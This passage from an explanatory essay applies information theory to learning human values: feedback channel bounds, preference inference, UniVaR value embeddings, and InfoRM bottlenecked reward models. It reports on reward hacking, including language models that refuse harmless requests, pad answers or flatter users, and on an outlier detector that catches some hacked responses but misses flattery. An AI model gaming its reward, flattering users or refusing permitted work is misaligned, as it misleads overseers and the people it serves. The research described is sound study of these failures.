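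Rare considerations are a problem here too. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate in practice, so redundancy means that at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing either part. If danger applies in 0.1 per cent of cases, whether it applies in a given case has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. If ε is larger than that, Λ can include danger even when one of the parts contains no information about it, and Bob's summary may then omit it.

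*Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of Wentworth's research programme, distinguishes the claim that learners converge from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of what they converge on. The first could be true without the second, in which case the evidence about babies and neural networks would still hold, but the theorem would not explain it.

### Feedback as a second compression

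Even simple values have to reach a learner somehow, usually through feedback. Between what people want, U, and the feedback they give, Y, Cao places a further step, H, which makes a chain U → H → Y. H is the judgement that a person forms before expressing it as a click or a rating. Both steps lose information, and each has a capacity that can depend on the context S:

C_cog(s) = max I(U;H | S=s)

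C_art(s) = max I(H;Y | S=s)

The maximum runs over the ways in which people are able to judge, for C_cog, or to express a judgement, for C_art. The capacity of the whole chain is the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts:

C = E[min{C_cog(S), C_art(S)}]

No processing of Y can recover more than C bits about U. A better rating form can raise C_art, but this won't help if the annotator never noticed the problem. Cao thinks judgement is often the step that lets less information through.

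The minimum chance of error given earlier, 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M for M equally likely targets, becomes a minimum loss when multiplied by L, the least that acting on the wrong target can cost. Turning the formula round gives the capacity that a learner needs to get its average loss down to r:

C ≥ (1 − r/L) log₂ M − 1

With 1,024 targets and L = 1, an average loss of 0.05 requires at least 8.5 bits. Simpler values lower the requirement. With 32 targets, 4 bits are enough to bring the minimum down to zero. So the bottleneck post and Cao's paper are compatible, although one presents compression as a help and the other as an obstacle. Compression that makes the values simpler reduces M, while compression between the values and the feedback reduces C.

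Cao pairs this minimum with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how far a trained model's error can exceed its error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average error ≤ training error + √[(D_KL[P‖Q] + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Q is a probability distribution over models that the designer chooses before training, P is the distribution after training, and m is the number of samples. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only under the matched conditions that Cao specifies. Cao also shows that the KL divergence is on average at most mC plus further terms. Substituting this limit cancels m and leaves at least C/2 under the root, with C in nats. The loss never exceeds 1, so the substituted bound is uninformative once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Measuring the KL divergence directly might give a more useful bound.

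A more important limitation of the lower bound is that its model draws a new target U for every sample. That suits a service whose users each want something different. Cao concludes that extra labels cannot push the error below the bound, but if the target is one person's settled values, information from several answers can accumulate. Three answers at 4 bits each could in principle provide 12 bits, more than the 10 needed to single out one of 1,024 targets.

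Repetition removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next, so it can't correct the mistake when every annotator overlooks the same danger. Cao expects a model that has already learned the useful signal to keep fitting patterns in the feedback itself, and suggests that models may learn to flatter people this way.

### Preferences and planning flaws

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a perfect channel, which showed an observer exactly what a person would do in every situation, would not reveal what the person wants. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and has to find a pair for which p(R)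 = π.

Any reward function at all can belong to such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. One would hope to exclude contrived pairs like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the contrived ones are among the simplest, and construct three:

- (p_π, 0): the reward is always zero, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other, and the planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
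- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Three accounts could each explain the moves of someone who loses a game of chess. On the first, the player wanted nothing and moved by reflex. On the second, the player wanted to make exactly those moves. On the third, the player wanted to avoid exactly those moves, but made them because they always act against their own preferences.

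The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given the simplest planner-reward pair that fits π, a short instruction can output π by applying the planner to the reward. Another short instruction can turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant greater than that of the simplest pair. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language in which these instructions are short.

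The same reasoning applies to a more troubling case, in which the values are reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

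Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their reason is that a reasonable account of a person has to specify many biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes the same person judges this differently on different occasions.

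Lossy compression doesn't solve this problem. If Y is behaviour, (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same Y in every situation, so the distortion between them is zero. Nor can a lossy code be relied on to discard mistakes as noise, because many human mistakes are systematic. A code for behaviour keeps a bias that affects most decisions in the same direction, but may discard a rare act of conscience as noise.

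Low dimension and natural concepts don't help determine the sign either, since R and −R have the same dimensions and use the same concepts. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't determine it either, because a learner that matches the expert's feature averages does about as well as the expert under any permitted weights, including the true weights with every sign reversed. They acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. The table above therefore gives the number of demonstrations needed to match an expert's results, faults included, not the number needed to learn what the expert values.

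People nevertheless infer one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they tend to make. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set from which a learner could infer the rest with enough data. Specifying that set seems a much smaller job than writing down human values in full, but someone has to do it before compression starts.

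A defender of the evolutionary bottleneck could also point out that the theorem covers only behaviour. The brain might contain a reward signal and a planner in separate places, and anatomical evidence of this could rule out the more absurd pairs of planner and reward. Someone would still have to decide whether a signal in the brainstem represents what a person values or a temptation they would like to be rid of.

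### Losing one dimension

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that value is fragile: a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be nearly worthless. *Complexity of value* distinguishes this from the claim that our values are complex, in the sense that a few simple rules can't sum them up. Complexity concerns the rate a code would need, while fragility concerns the distortion. For example, getting one digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number wrong is an error of only 10 per cent if we count digits, but a total error if we judge by who answers, because the call doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend.

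Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An agent with all our values except a desire for novelty might find the best experience and replay it forever. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first in *In Praise of Boredom*, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

A weighted sum like Abbeel and Ng's can't represent this kind of loss. Losing one of ten equally weighted features removes at most 10 per cent of the maximum reward, but if value is more like a product of ten factors, setting one factor to zero reduces the total to zero. Anyone who measures distortion by adding up separate errors assumes that value is not fragile in this way.

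Values could be fragile and still have few dimensions, just as a phone number is short but useless with one wrong digit. Yudkowsky even writes that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those three qualities, although he calls making such a list "a fool's errand". But if values are fragile, having few dimensions may not make them suitable for lossy compression, because a code that captures nine dimensions out of ten may capture very little of what matters.

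The usual reply is that people can correct mistakes. Someone who reaches a wrong number can hang up and dial again, and a society that notices it has neglected something can start attending to it. But Yudkowsky's examples involve an agent that optimizes a fixed goal very hard when nobody can intervene. So how much fragility matters in practice depends on how much power a system has before anyone checks what its code left out.

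Even if values do have ten dimensions, knowing the number would not tell us which ten they are. Methods that find dimensions from data favour the ones that explain the most variation or predict the most choices. The 150 comparisons in the bottleneck post's proposed test would reveal dimensions that often affect choices, but could miss ones that rarely come up. If danger came up in 0.1 per cent of comparisons, there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of the 150 involved it.

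Boredom might be even harder to find. People rarely have to choose between a varied life and an endless repetition of one moment, and choosing between two chatbot answers never decides whether the future contains any conscious beings. If every available option satisfies a value, that value doesn't affect people's choices, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal it.

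## Learning a value embedding from model answers

People seldom face the choices that would reveal a value like boredom, but researchers can ask a language model about any choice and collect thousands of answers cheaply. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such answers to build UniVaR (Universal Value Representation), a neural network that turns questions and a model's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Answers that express similar values should end up close together.

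The paper states a bottleneck objective for values outright. It assumes that one part of what determines a model's behaviour, the value factor V, concerns values, and that the rest concerns things like wording, syntax and style. If Z is the embedding, the aim is to

maximise I(V;Z) − H(Z)

UniVaR computes one embedding for each input, so H(Z) equals the rate I(X;Z), at least if there are finitely many possible embeddings. The formula is then the information bottleneck with V as the relevance variable and β = 1. At that β, no code scores better than an empty one, so an embedding that gives every answer the same coordinates scores as well as one that records a model's values perfectly and nothing else. The formula is best read as a statement of the researchers' goal, and they trained the network on a different formula.

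### Two sets of answers in place of the value factor

Nobody can observe V, because many developers keep their models' weights private, and even with access to the weights, nobody knows how to separate the part that determines values from the rest. Cahyawijaya and colleagues therefore use the models' answers. An answer to a dilemma like the trolley problem should reveal something about a model's values, while an answer to an arithmetic question reveals almost nothing. Any single answer covers only a small part of a model's values, so the researchers group several answers into a set.

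They then use multi-view learning, which other researchers have applied to recognising faces. Two photographs of one person in different light have the face in common and not much else, so a network that learns to match them has to represent the face. UniVaR's counterpart to the two photographs is two sets of questions and answers, X₁ and X₂, from the same model in the same language. The network computes an embedding for each, Z₁ and Z₂, and training aims to

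maximise I(Z₁;Z₂)

This objective doesn't explicitly penalize rate. The compression comes from the matching, because a detail that appears in only one of the sets doesn't help match that set to its partner.

Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so the researchers minimise a substitute called the InfoNCE loss. Each training step uses a batch of B = 64 pairs of sets. For every first set, the network has to pick out its partner from among the second sets in the batch:

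L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(Z₁ᵢ, Z₂ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(Z₁ᵢ, Z₂ⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the correct partner. Random guessing among B = 64 candidates produces a loss of log B, or 6 bits. The amount by which the loss L falls below this is a lower bound on the mutual information: I(Z₁;Z₂) ≥ log B − L.

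An error in this scheme is a failure to match two sets of answers from the same source. The error is larger when the correct match received less probability, regardless of what the answers were about or how much was at stake.

The method works as intended only if values are all that the two sets have in common. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the network will also retain any other information the sets share, which they write as I(X₁;X₂|V).

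### From 87 values to a million answers

The researchers began with 87 reference values from social science, including the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and a second model, Mixtral, turned the scenarios into questions, such as whether it is better to share the credit for a success or take all of it. After a manual check, 4,296 questions remained, and adding four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480.

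A translation program translated the questions into 25 languages, and each model answered in the languages it supported. The program then translated the non-English questions and answers into English, so that the language would not reveal the source. Eight models supplied the training data, about a million question-answer pairs, and the researchers kept seven others for testing.

Earlier research found that a model can express different values in different languages, so Cahyawijaya and colleagues treat ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as separate sources of values. The 15 models and 25 languages give 127 model-language pairs, since most models support only some of the languages.

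This design avoids one problem from the worked example by giving each reference value about 50 questions, so values that rarely come up in ordinary conversation get as much data as common ones. However, a value that isn't on the list may get no questions.

### How well UniVaR identifies the source

To test the embedding, the researchers took new questions from three established questionnaires and from ValuePrism, a dataset of situations and the values relevant to them. They used two methods to identify which of the 127 pairs had produced an answer. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the pair from the labels of the 50 closest labelled answers. The linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate.

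| Embedding | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe, first guess | Linear probe, top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed, from which UniVaR's training started | 1.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| LaBSE, the best baseline | 4.0% | 11.8% | 47.5% |
| UniVaR, up to five answers per set | 20.4% | 18.7% | 61.7% |

UniVaR was five times as accurate as the best general-purpose embedding when the source was identified from nearest neighbours, but only 1.6 times as accurate with a linear probe. This is probably because general-purpose embeddings mostly represent the topic, so the nearest neighbours of an answer about vaccination are other answers about vaccination. A linear probe can give less weight to the coordinates that represent the topic. Much of the information about the source was therefore already in the general-purpose embeddings, and UniVaR's training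 made it more prominent by suppressing the topic. Making it more prominent is an achievement for a lossy code, whether or not the information is about values.

UniVaR's nearest-neighbour accuracy was between 17.5 and 21.5 per cent for all four sources of questions, and it was no lower for the two sources whose values overlapped least with the training data. Cahyawijaya and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding generalises to unfamiliar values, but writing habits that appear in answers on every subject would give the same result.

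### Values or fingerprints

The training signal can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent samples of one source's answers. Someone who already knows the source then learns nothing more about X₂ by reading X₁, so everything the two sets share is information about which source it was. The eight training models cover 42 model-language pairs, which gives

I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ H(source) ≤ log₂ 42 ≈ 5.4 bits

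A network that only recognised the source would reach this maximum. The relevance variable is in effect the name of the model and the language, and the researchers supplied it when they labelled the data. Any stable trait that remains after translation into English counts as a value.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues list writing style and the effects of a model's architecture among the things a good value embedding should leave out. Translation and paraphrase remove only some of this information. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell five chat models apart by their answers to ordinary prompts, which were not chosen to bring out values. Accuracy was about 97 per cent on the original answers and still 91.8 per cent after another model had translated them into Chinese. With one-paragraph summaries of the answers, it was 58.1 per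 cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Some of the differences were in how much the answers included. ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations and Claude shorter ones, a difference that translation preserves.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model paraphrase whole answers, then removing the formatting, punctuation, capitals, and opening and closing words. A classifier still identified which of eight models had written the original answer 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

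To test for this, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran UniVaR on questions that shouldn't elicit values, such as a request to implement a string-searching algorithm in Python. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 20.4 to about 2.6 per cent, while the general-purpose embeddings scored between 2.6 and 6.6 per cent. This is good evidence that UniVaR does not depend on a signature found in everything a model writes.

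However, models also have little freedom in how they answer coding questions. The classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained had nothing to do with values, yet it was right 95 per cent of the time on requests for arguments or advice, 36 per cent on rewriting tasks and 39 per cent on tasks that combined given sources. UniVaR's test questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, where fingerprints are strongest, so a pure fingerprint detector would also do worse on the control. UniVaR's accuracy fell by a factor of eight and the classifier's by less than three, so values may well explain part of UniVaR's drop. UniVaR's drop may also be larger because it was trained only on value questions.

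A closer control would use open-ended prompts with little at stake, such as a question about how tides work or a request for a story about a lighthouse. Modarres and colleagues identified the model 85 per cent of the time from explanations and 88 per cent from creative writing, so models' styles can differ a lot on these prompts. If UniVaR's accuracy also fell sharply on them, the case that it represents values would be much stronger.

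Embeddings can also retain traces of translation. In a separate test on speeches from the European Parliament, the researchers tried to identify the original language of an English text from its embedding. They succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time with UniVaR, compared with 12.3 to 17.6 per cent with the other embeddings. When they rearranged the texts into questions and answers, the format of UniVaR's training data, the figure for UniVaR rose to 17.1 per cent. That was still lower than for all but one of the other embeddings, so UniVaR seems to retain weaker traces of translation than most of the others.

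### Reading the map

Cahyawijaya and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Answers in the same language from different models tended to cluster, with Chinese near Japanese and Korean, and German near French and Spanish. English was some way from the other European languages. The researchers note that the World Values Survey's cultural map also puts English-speaking countries in a separate group, which they attribute to colonisation and migration. The gap in the embeddings may have a simpler explanation, because the English answers were the only ones that didn't go through the translation program.

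Other parts of the map fit the cultural reading better. Arabic was close to Indonesian and Malay, though it is unrelated to them as a language, and the researchers suggest that Islamic values connect them. Aya and JAIS, two models whose training data included a lot of translated text, gave similar embeddings in all their languages. Their non-English answers went through the same translation program as the other models' answers, so if traces of that program dominated the embedding, these answers should also have separated by language.

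Individual answers can be hard to interpret. When asked in English whether to get an experimental vaccine or wait, ChatGPT said it could not give personalised medical advice and recommended seeing a professional. In Chinese, it called vaccination very important and advised getting it soon, though it also suggested that anyone with doubts see a doctor. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe the contrast as freedom of choice against social responsibility. The English reply could equally be a standard disclaimer that the developer had trained more thoroughly in English. It is debatable whether a disclaimer expresses a value, and the embedding can't settle that question.

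The same ambiguity affects an experiment in which the researchers tried to change a model's values. They trained Phi-2, a small model whose training data were in English, to prefer answers other models had given in Chinese over answers given in English. Its embeddings moved steadily from the English region of the map towards the Chinese one. Its answers came to put more weight on family and tradition, but they also picked up clumsy phrases such as "promote the promotion of friendship". Training on whole answers changes style as well as values, so the movement on the map could reflect either or both.

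### Values that every model shares

A trait helps to identify a source only if the sources differ in it. Suppose that each of the 42 training sources either has a certain trait or lacks it, and that all of them supply equal amounts of data. The information that the trait carries about the source is then the entropy of the split:

| Sources with the trait | Information about the source |
|---|---|
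| 21 of 42 | 1 bit |
| 41 of 42 | 0.16 bits |
| 42 of 42 | 0 bits |

If half the sources tend to end their answers with a word of encouragement, that habit carries one bit of information about which source wrote an answer. If all but one source refuse to help with poisoning, the refusal carries about a sixth of a bit. If every source refuses, it carries none, and UniVaR's training then does not reward the network for representing the refusal, even with hundreds of questions about poison in the data.

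People's choices fail to reveal a value like boredom for the same reason. The considerations that nearly all models share probably include some of the most serious ones, because developers train their models to avoid the same serious harms. The researchers deliberately favoured models with safety or preference training, which makes such agreement more likely.

What counts as a value therefore depends on which models are compared. Adding one model without safety training would make the refusal informative, even though the other models had not changed. The embedding may still be useful for its stated purpose of comparing models, since a comparison is mostly about differences. It is much less suitable as an inventory of what a model values or as a target for training another model, because a system could match the embedding closely and still lack something that all the original models shared.

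### Fixing the axes in advance

A researcher can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what to measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition, benevolence and power. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey and marked each one as counting for or against some of the ten values. A model's position is then

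v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a|q) φ(a)

Here P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) converts the answer into a score on each axis. The weight w_q is +1, −1 or 0 for each axis, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Because the model answers on a fixed scale, its prose style cannot directly affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues placed 106 models and about 95,000 human respondents in this space. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other, and about 92 per cent of the squared distance came from a difference in averages. Of the 12 closed models reported in detail, nine were closest to the same type of person, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the human sample. UniVaR's training might miss a difference from people that the models share, because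 that difference would not help to tell the models apart.

The models' answers also varied little. For about half of the 21 models reported in detail, they varied less than the answers of any national population. This is less surprising, because the variation within a model comes from asking it the same questions in 625 different situations, while the variation within a country comes from asking different people.

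Fixing the axes also fixes the distortion. Cahyawijaya and colleagues object that surveys with between 6 and 19 dimensions give an incomplete picture of values, so they wanted an embedding with many more. Arithmetic supports their objection, since reducing 242 average answers to ten sums leaves at least 232 independent ways to change the answers without changing the sums. For example, two models can get the same score for tradition when one cares about religion and the other about obeying parents. Zhang and colleagues accept that scales designed for people may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart. Most of their prompts were also in English.

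UniVaR still depends on such lists to some extent, because its 87 reference values come partly from the same survey and theory. Both methods rely on social scientists to decide what to ask, but UniVaR then keeps what distinguishes the sources, while the fixed axes keep sums computed with the annotators' weights.

Those weights can preserve a value that every model shares, but they don't reflect how much is at stake in each question. If an axis adds up 25 equally weighted questions, a model that completely reverses its answer to one of them moves by only 4 per cent of the axis's range, even if that question is whether it is acceptable to let someone die.

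## Reward models with an information bottleneck

UniVaR and the fixed survey axes describe existing models. A reward model helps to shape new ones, so errors in its scores end up in their behaviour. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an information bottleneck inside the reward model to try to remove such errors. Its relevance variable is an annotator's choice between two responses.

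### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations, train a reward model on preference data, and then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its responses score higher. The standard reward model gives each response x a score r(x) and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

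P(annotator chooses x₁ over x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance that the annotator chooses the higher-scoring response.

Reward hacking occurs when the last stage of training raises the scores without making the responses better. Typically, score and quality rise together at first, then the score keeps rising as quality falls. The language model may refuse harmless requests, repeat itself at length, or copy a style without saying anything useful.

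Annotators often favour detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. This shortcut does little damage until a language model is trained on the reward. Padding an answer is easier than adding useful detail, so once training rewards length, longer answers are no longer reliably more detailed. A reward model can learn the shortcut even when its training data seem to discourage it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard reward model, although the preferred responses in its training data were shorter on average.

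### How InfoRM works

InfoRM adds a narrow, noisy stage between reading a response and scoring it:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a response x. An extra output layer, the encoder, produces a list of means m(x) and a list of standard deviations s(x). Each list had 128 numbers in the version that worked best.
2. The code is T = m(x) + s(x)ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise for each number. The papers call T a latent representation, but it has nothing to do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.
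3. A small network g, the decoder, turns T into a single score.

The noise makes the rate meaningful, since I(X;T) would otherwise be constant or infinite. Miao and colleagues write their objective as

maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T|Y)

The second term is the information that T keeps about the responses beyond what the annotator's choice accounts for. In their derivation they replace it with the whole rate, I(X;T), which is never smaller. The loss they actually train on is therefore a version of the standard bottleneck. For a pair with chosen response x₁ and rejected response x₂, training maximises

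log σ(g(T₁) − g(T₂)) − β [KL₁ + KL₂]

The first part is the preference term, which is the ordinary reward-model objective. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of a response's code is from a standard Gaussian that is the same for all responses. Every number in the code contributes

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If m = 0 and s = 1 for every response, the KL term is zero and that number is pure noise. Moving the mean to 1 raises the term to half a nat, or about 0.7 bits. Averaged over responses, the KL term is an upper limit on the rate.

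Miao and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.1, which is a severe penalty because the label on a pair contains at most one bit. InfoRM agrees with annotators on about 73 per cent of test pairs, and a code with that accuracy can carry at most 0.46 bits about their choices. If accuracy in training is similar, an empty code would score better on the training objective once the KL terms for both responses together averaged more than 4.6 bits.

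The reward model makes an error when it assigns a low probability to the response the annotator chose, so the annotators' choices determine what information counts as relevant. The loss averages these errors over the preference data, which gives a pair of responses about a drug overdose the same weight as a pair about a limerick.

### Considerations that share a codeword

In the worked example, where each consideration needed its own code, compression would discard danger at β = 0.1. The result is different for a reward model because it doesn't have to record which consideration applied.

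Suppose no two of the four considerations ever apply to the same case. Then three codewords are enough, "accept", "reject" and "undecided". If the code already covers clarity, courtesy and sourcing, adding danger moves 0.1 per cent of cases out of "undecided". This adds 0.001 bits of information about the verdict, as before, but raises the rate by only 0.0004 bits instead of 0.0124, so danger is easily worth including at β = 0.1.

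As with the crude joke and the wrong dosage, however, the dangerous answer gets the same codeword as a muddled one, so training discourages dangerous answers no more strongly than muddled ones.

The reward model also has to learn the rare pattern. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that ordinary reward models can do this surprisingly well. They added pairs of responses that were identical except that one was in bold, and marked the bold one as better. These pairs made up only 0.7 per cent of the training data, yet the model scored the bold version higher 89 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without them. The pattern was spurious, but a reward model needs the same sensitivity to learn a rare but serious consideration.

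### InfoRM against simulated and real annotators

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human. The gold model labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used the smaller models to train a language model. With a standard reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators.

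This is good evidence that the bottleneck helps against noise. But this kind of mislabelling follows no pattern in the responses, so it gives a code nothing to preserve. The simulation did not test a bias that the annotators share.

The experiments with real preferences used Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless responses, and GPT-4 judged the results. On requests for help, the language model trained with InfoRM won 54.5 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with a standard reward model won 12.0 per cent, with ties in the rest. InfoRM's lead over WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models, was smaller, at 41.1 to 25.5 per cent.

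### Flagging hacked responses as outliers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the method to detect reward hacking. They noticed that hacked responses have unusual codes. To measure this, they take responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their codes. A new response with code t then has the distance

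D(t) = √[(t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to how much the codes normally vary in that direction. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first and 5 standard deviations in the second.

If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The detector flags a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. In 128 dimensions, a typical distance is about 11.3 and the cut-off is about 13.0. Real codes aren't exactly Gaussian, so the researchers first discard the most extreme original responses.

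Without hacking, the detector should flag about 1 per cent of responses. In the experiments with a standard reward model, the flagged share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply. Developers can stop training when the share rises. They can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward to discourage outliers throughout training.

To check whether the outliers were hacked responses, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of typical symptoms, including excessive caution, missing the point, and verbose or repetitive text. The responses GPT-4 picked out had much larger distances than the others, and this held for four language models and 15 datasets. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably match GPT-4's labels, so the compact code seems to make this kind of hacking easier to spot.

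However, the list leaves out flattery. If the original language model already flattered users, more flattery may not produce unusual codes. If responses become dangerous in a way that T doesn't record, the distance won't change. The penalty on D would also discourage responses that are unusual but right, such as a refusal that very few prompts call for.

Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with standard reward models, ensembles and WARM on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On requests for help, InfoRM won more often than it lost against every alternative. The results were less clear on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, which have the highest stakes. The "drift penalty" in the table is the usual safeguard against reward hacking. It keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their original values. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and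 the percentage it lost, and the rest were ties.

| Language model | InfoRM against standard | InfoRM against standard with drift penalty | InfoRM with outlier penalty against standard with drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

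Without the outlier penalty, InfoRM did slightly worse than the usual safeguard on Llama 3 and clearly worse on Qwen2.5. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some hacking remained on these prompts. Compressing the reward model was evidently not enough there, and how far training could move the language model also mattered.

Other groups have had mixed results with InfoRM. When Li and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 62.8 per cent, the same as before training, compared with 63.3 per cent for a standard reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a worse failure in mathematics. As training went on, the language model often cut its solutions short and left out the required format for the final answer, and accuracy collapsed. Heavy compression could lose a small but decisive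 detail such as the answer format, although the paper does not trace the failure to the bottleneck.

### Which features survive the bottleneck

Win rates do not show what information a bottleneck has discarded. Liu and Shukla (*Compression at a Cost*, listed for ICML 2026) examined this directly in reward models trained on safety-oriented preferences. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck and tracked which meaningful features survived at different values of β.

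The bottleneck removed spurious features entirely, as intended, but it also weakened features relevant to safety. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response, ordinary reward models scored higher on average than the bottlenecked model at its best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety auditors but makes general preference modelling worse.

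Miao and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench, where InfoRM beat the standard reward model by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on all four language models. The training data may explain some of the difference, because Miao and colleagues trained on preferences about helpfulness as well as harm. If nearly all the pairs concern safety, Y carries little information about whether a calculation is correct, and a bottleneck can discard the model's information about calculations while barely worsening its objective.

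This explanation works less well for the safety features, which weakened even though the labels should have protected them. These features may have shared codewords, since threats, insults and instructions for making weapons may all predict rejection, and the code only has to preserve that prediction. If so, a weaker feature would mean that the reward model still rejects such responses but represents the reasons less distinctly. The second autoencoder, which is itself lossy, may also have missed information that the code still contained.

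### A smaller angle is not a lower rate

Safety distinctions can also shrink in a reward model that has no bottleneck. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two strong open reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses to medical or financial questions, with the harmful advice marked as preferred. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher in 799 test pairs. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in 88 per cent of them, although seven of the test's eight subjects, such as law and sport, were not in the fine-tuning data.

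The researchers measured the angle between the model's activations for a sound response and a harmful response to the same question. It fell from 27.6° to 3.5°. It also fell to about 4° in a control experiment, where both responses were sound and the researchers marked the politer one as preferred. The control model scored the harmful response higher in only 9.5 per cent of the test pairs. The angle therefore shrank whichever preference the researchers trained the model on.

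Puri and Prakash call this "geometric compression", which is different from a reduction in rate. A network without added noise can move two activations closer together without losing information about the text, as long as they remain distinct. In InfoRM, noise would make two codes that moved close together harder to tell apart, so the rate would fall. The control model still ranked sound advice above harmful advice about 90 per cent of the time, so the distinction was still there.

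The model's score depends on the angle between the activation and a fixed scoring direction. A smaller angle gives a higher score, and a small rotation was enough to change which response scored higher. In the original Llama-based model, sound responses were on average 14.9° closer to the scoring direction than harmful ones. Training on politeness reduced this gap to 1.2°, and training on harmful advice reversed it, leaving harmful responses closer by 1° to 1.5°. The gap shrank before it reversed. After 10 of 63 training steps, it had narrowed by 70 per cent, but sound responses were still closer.

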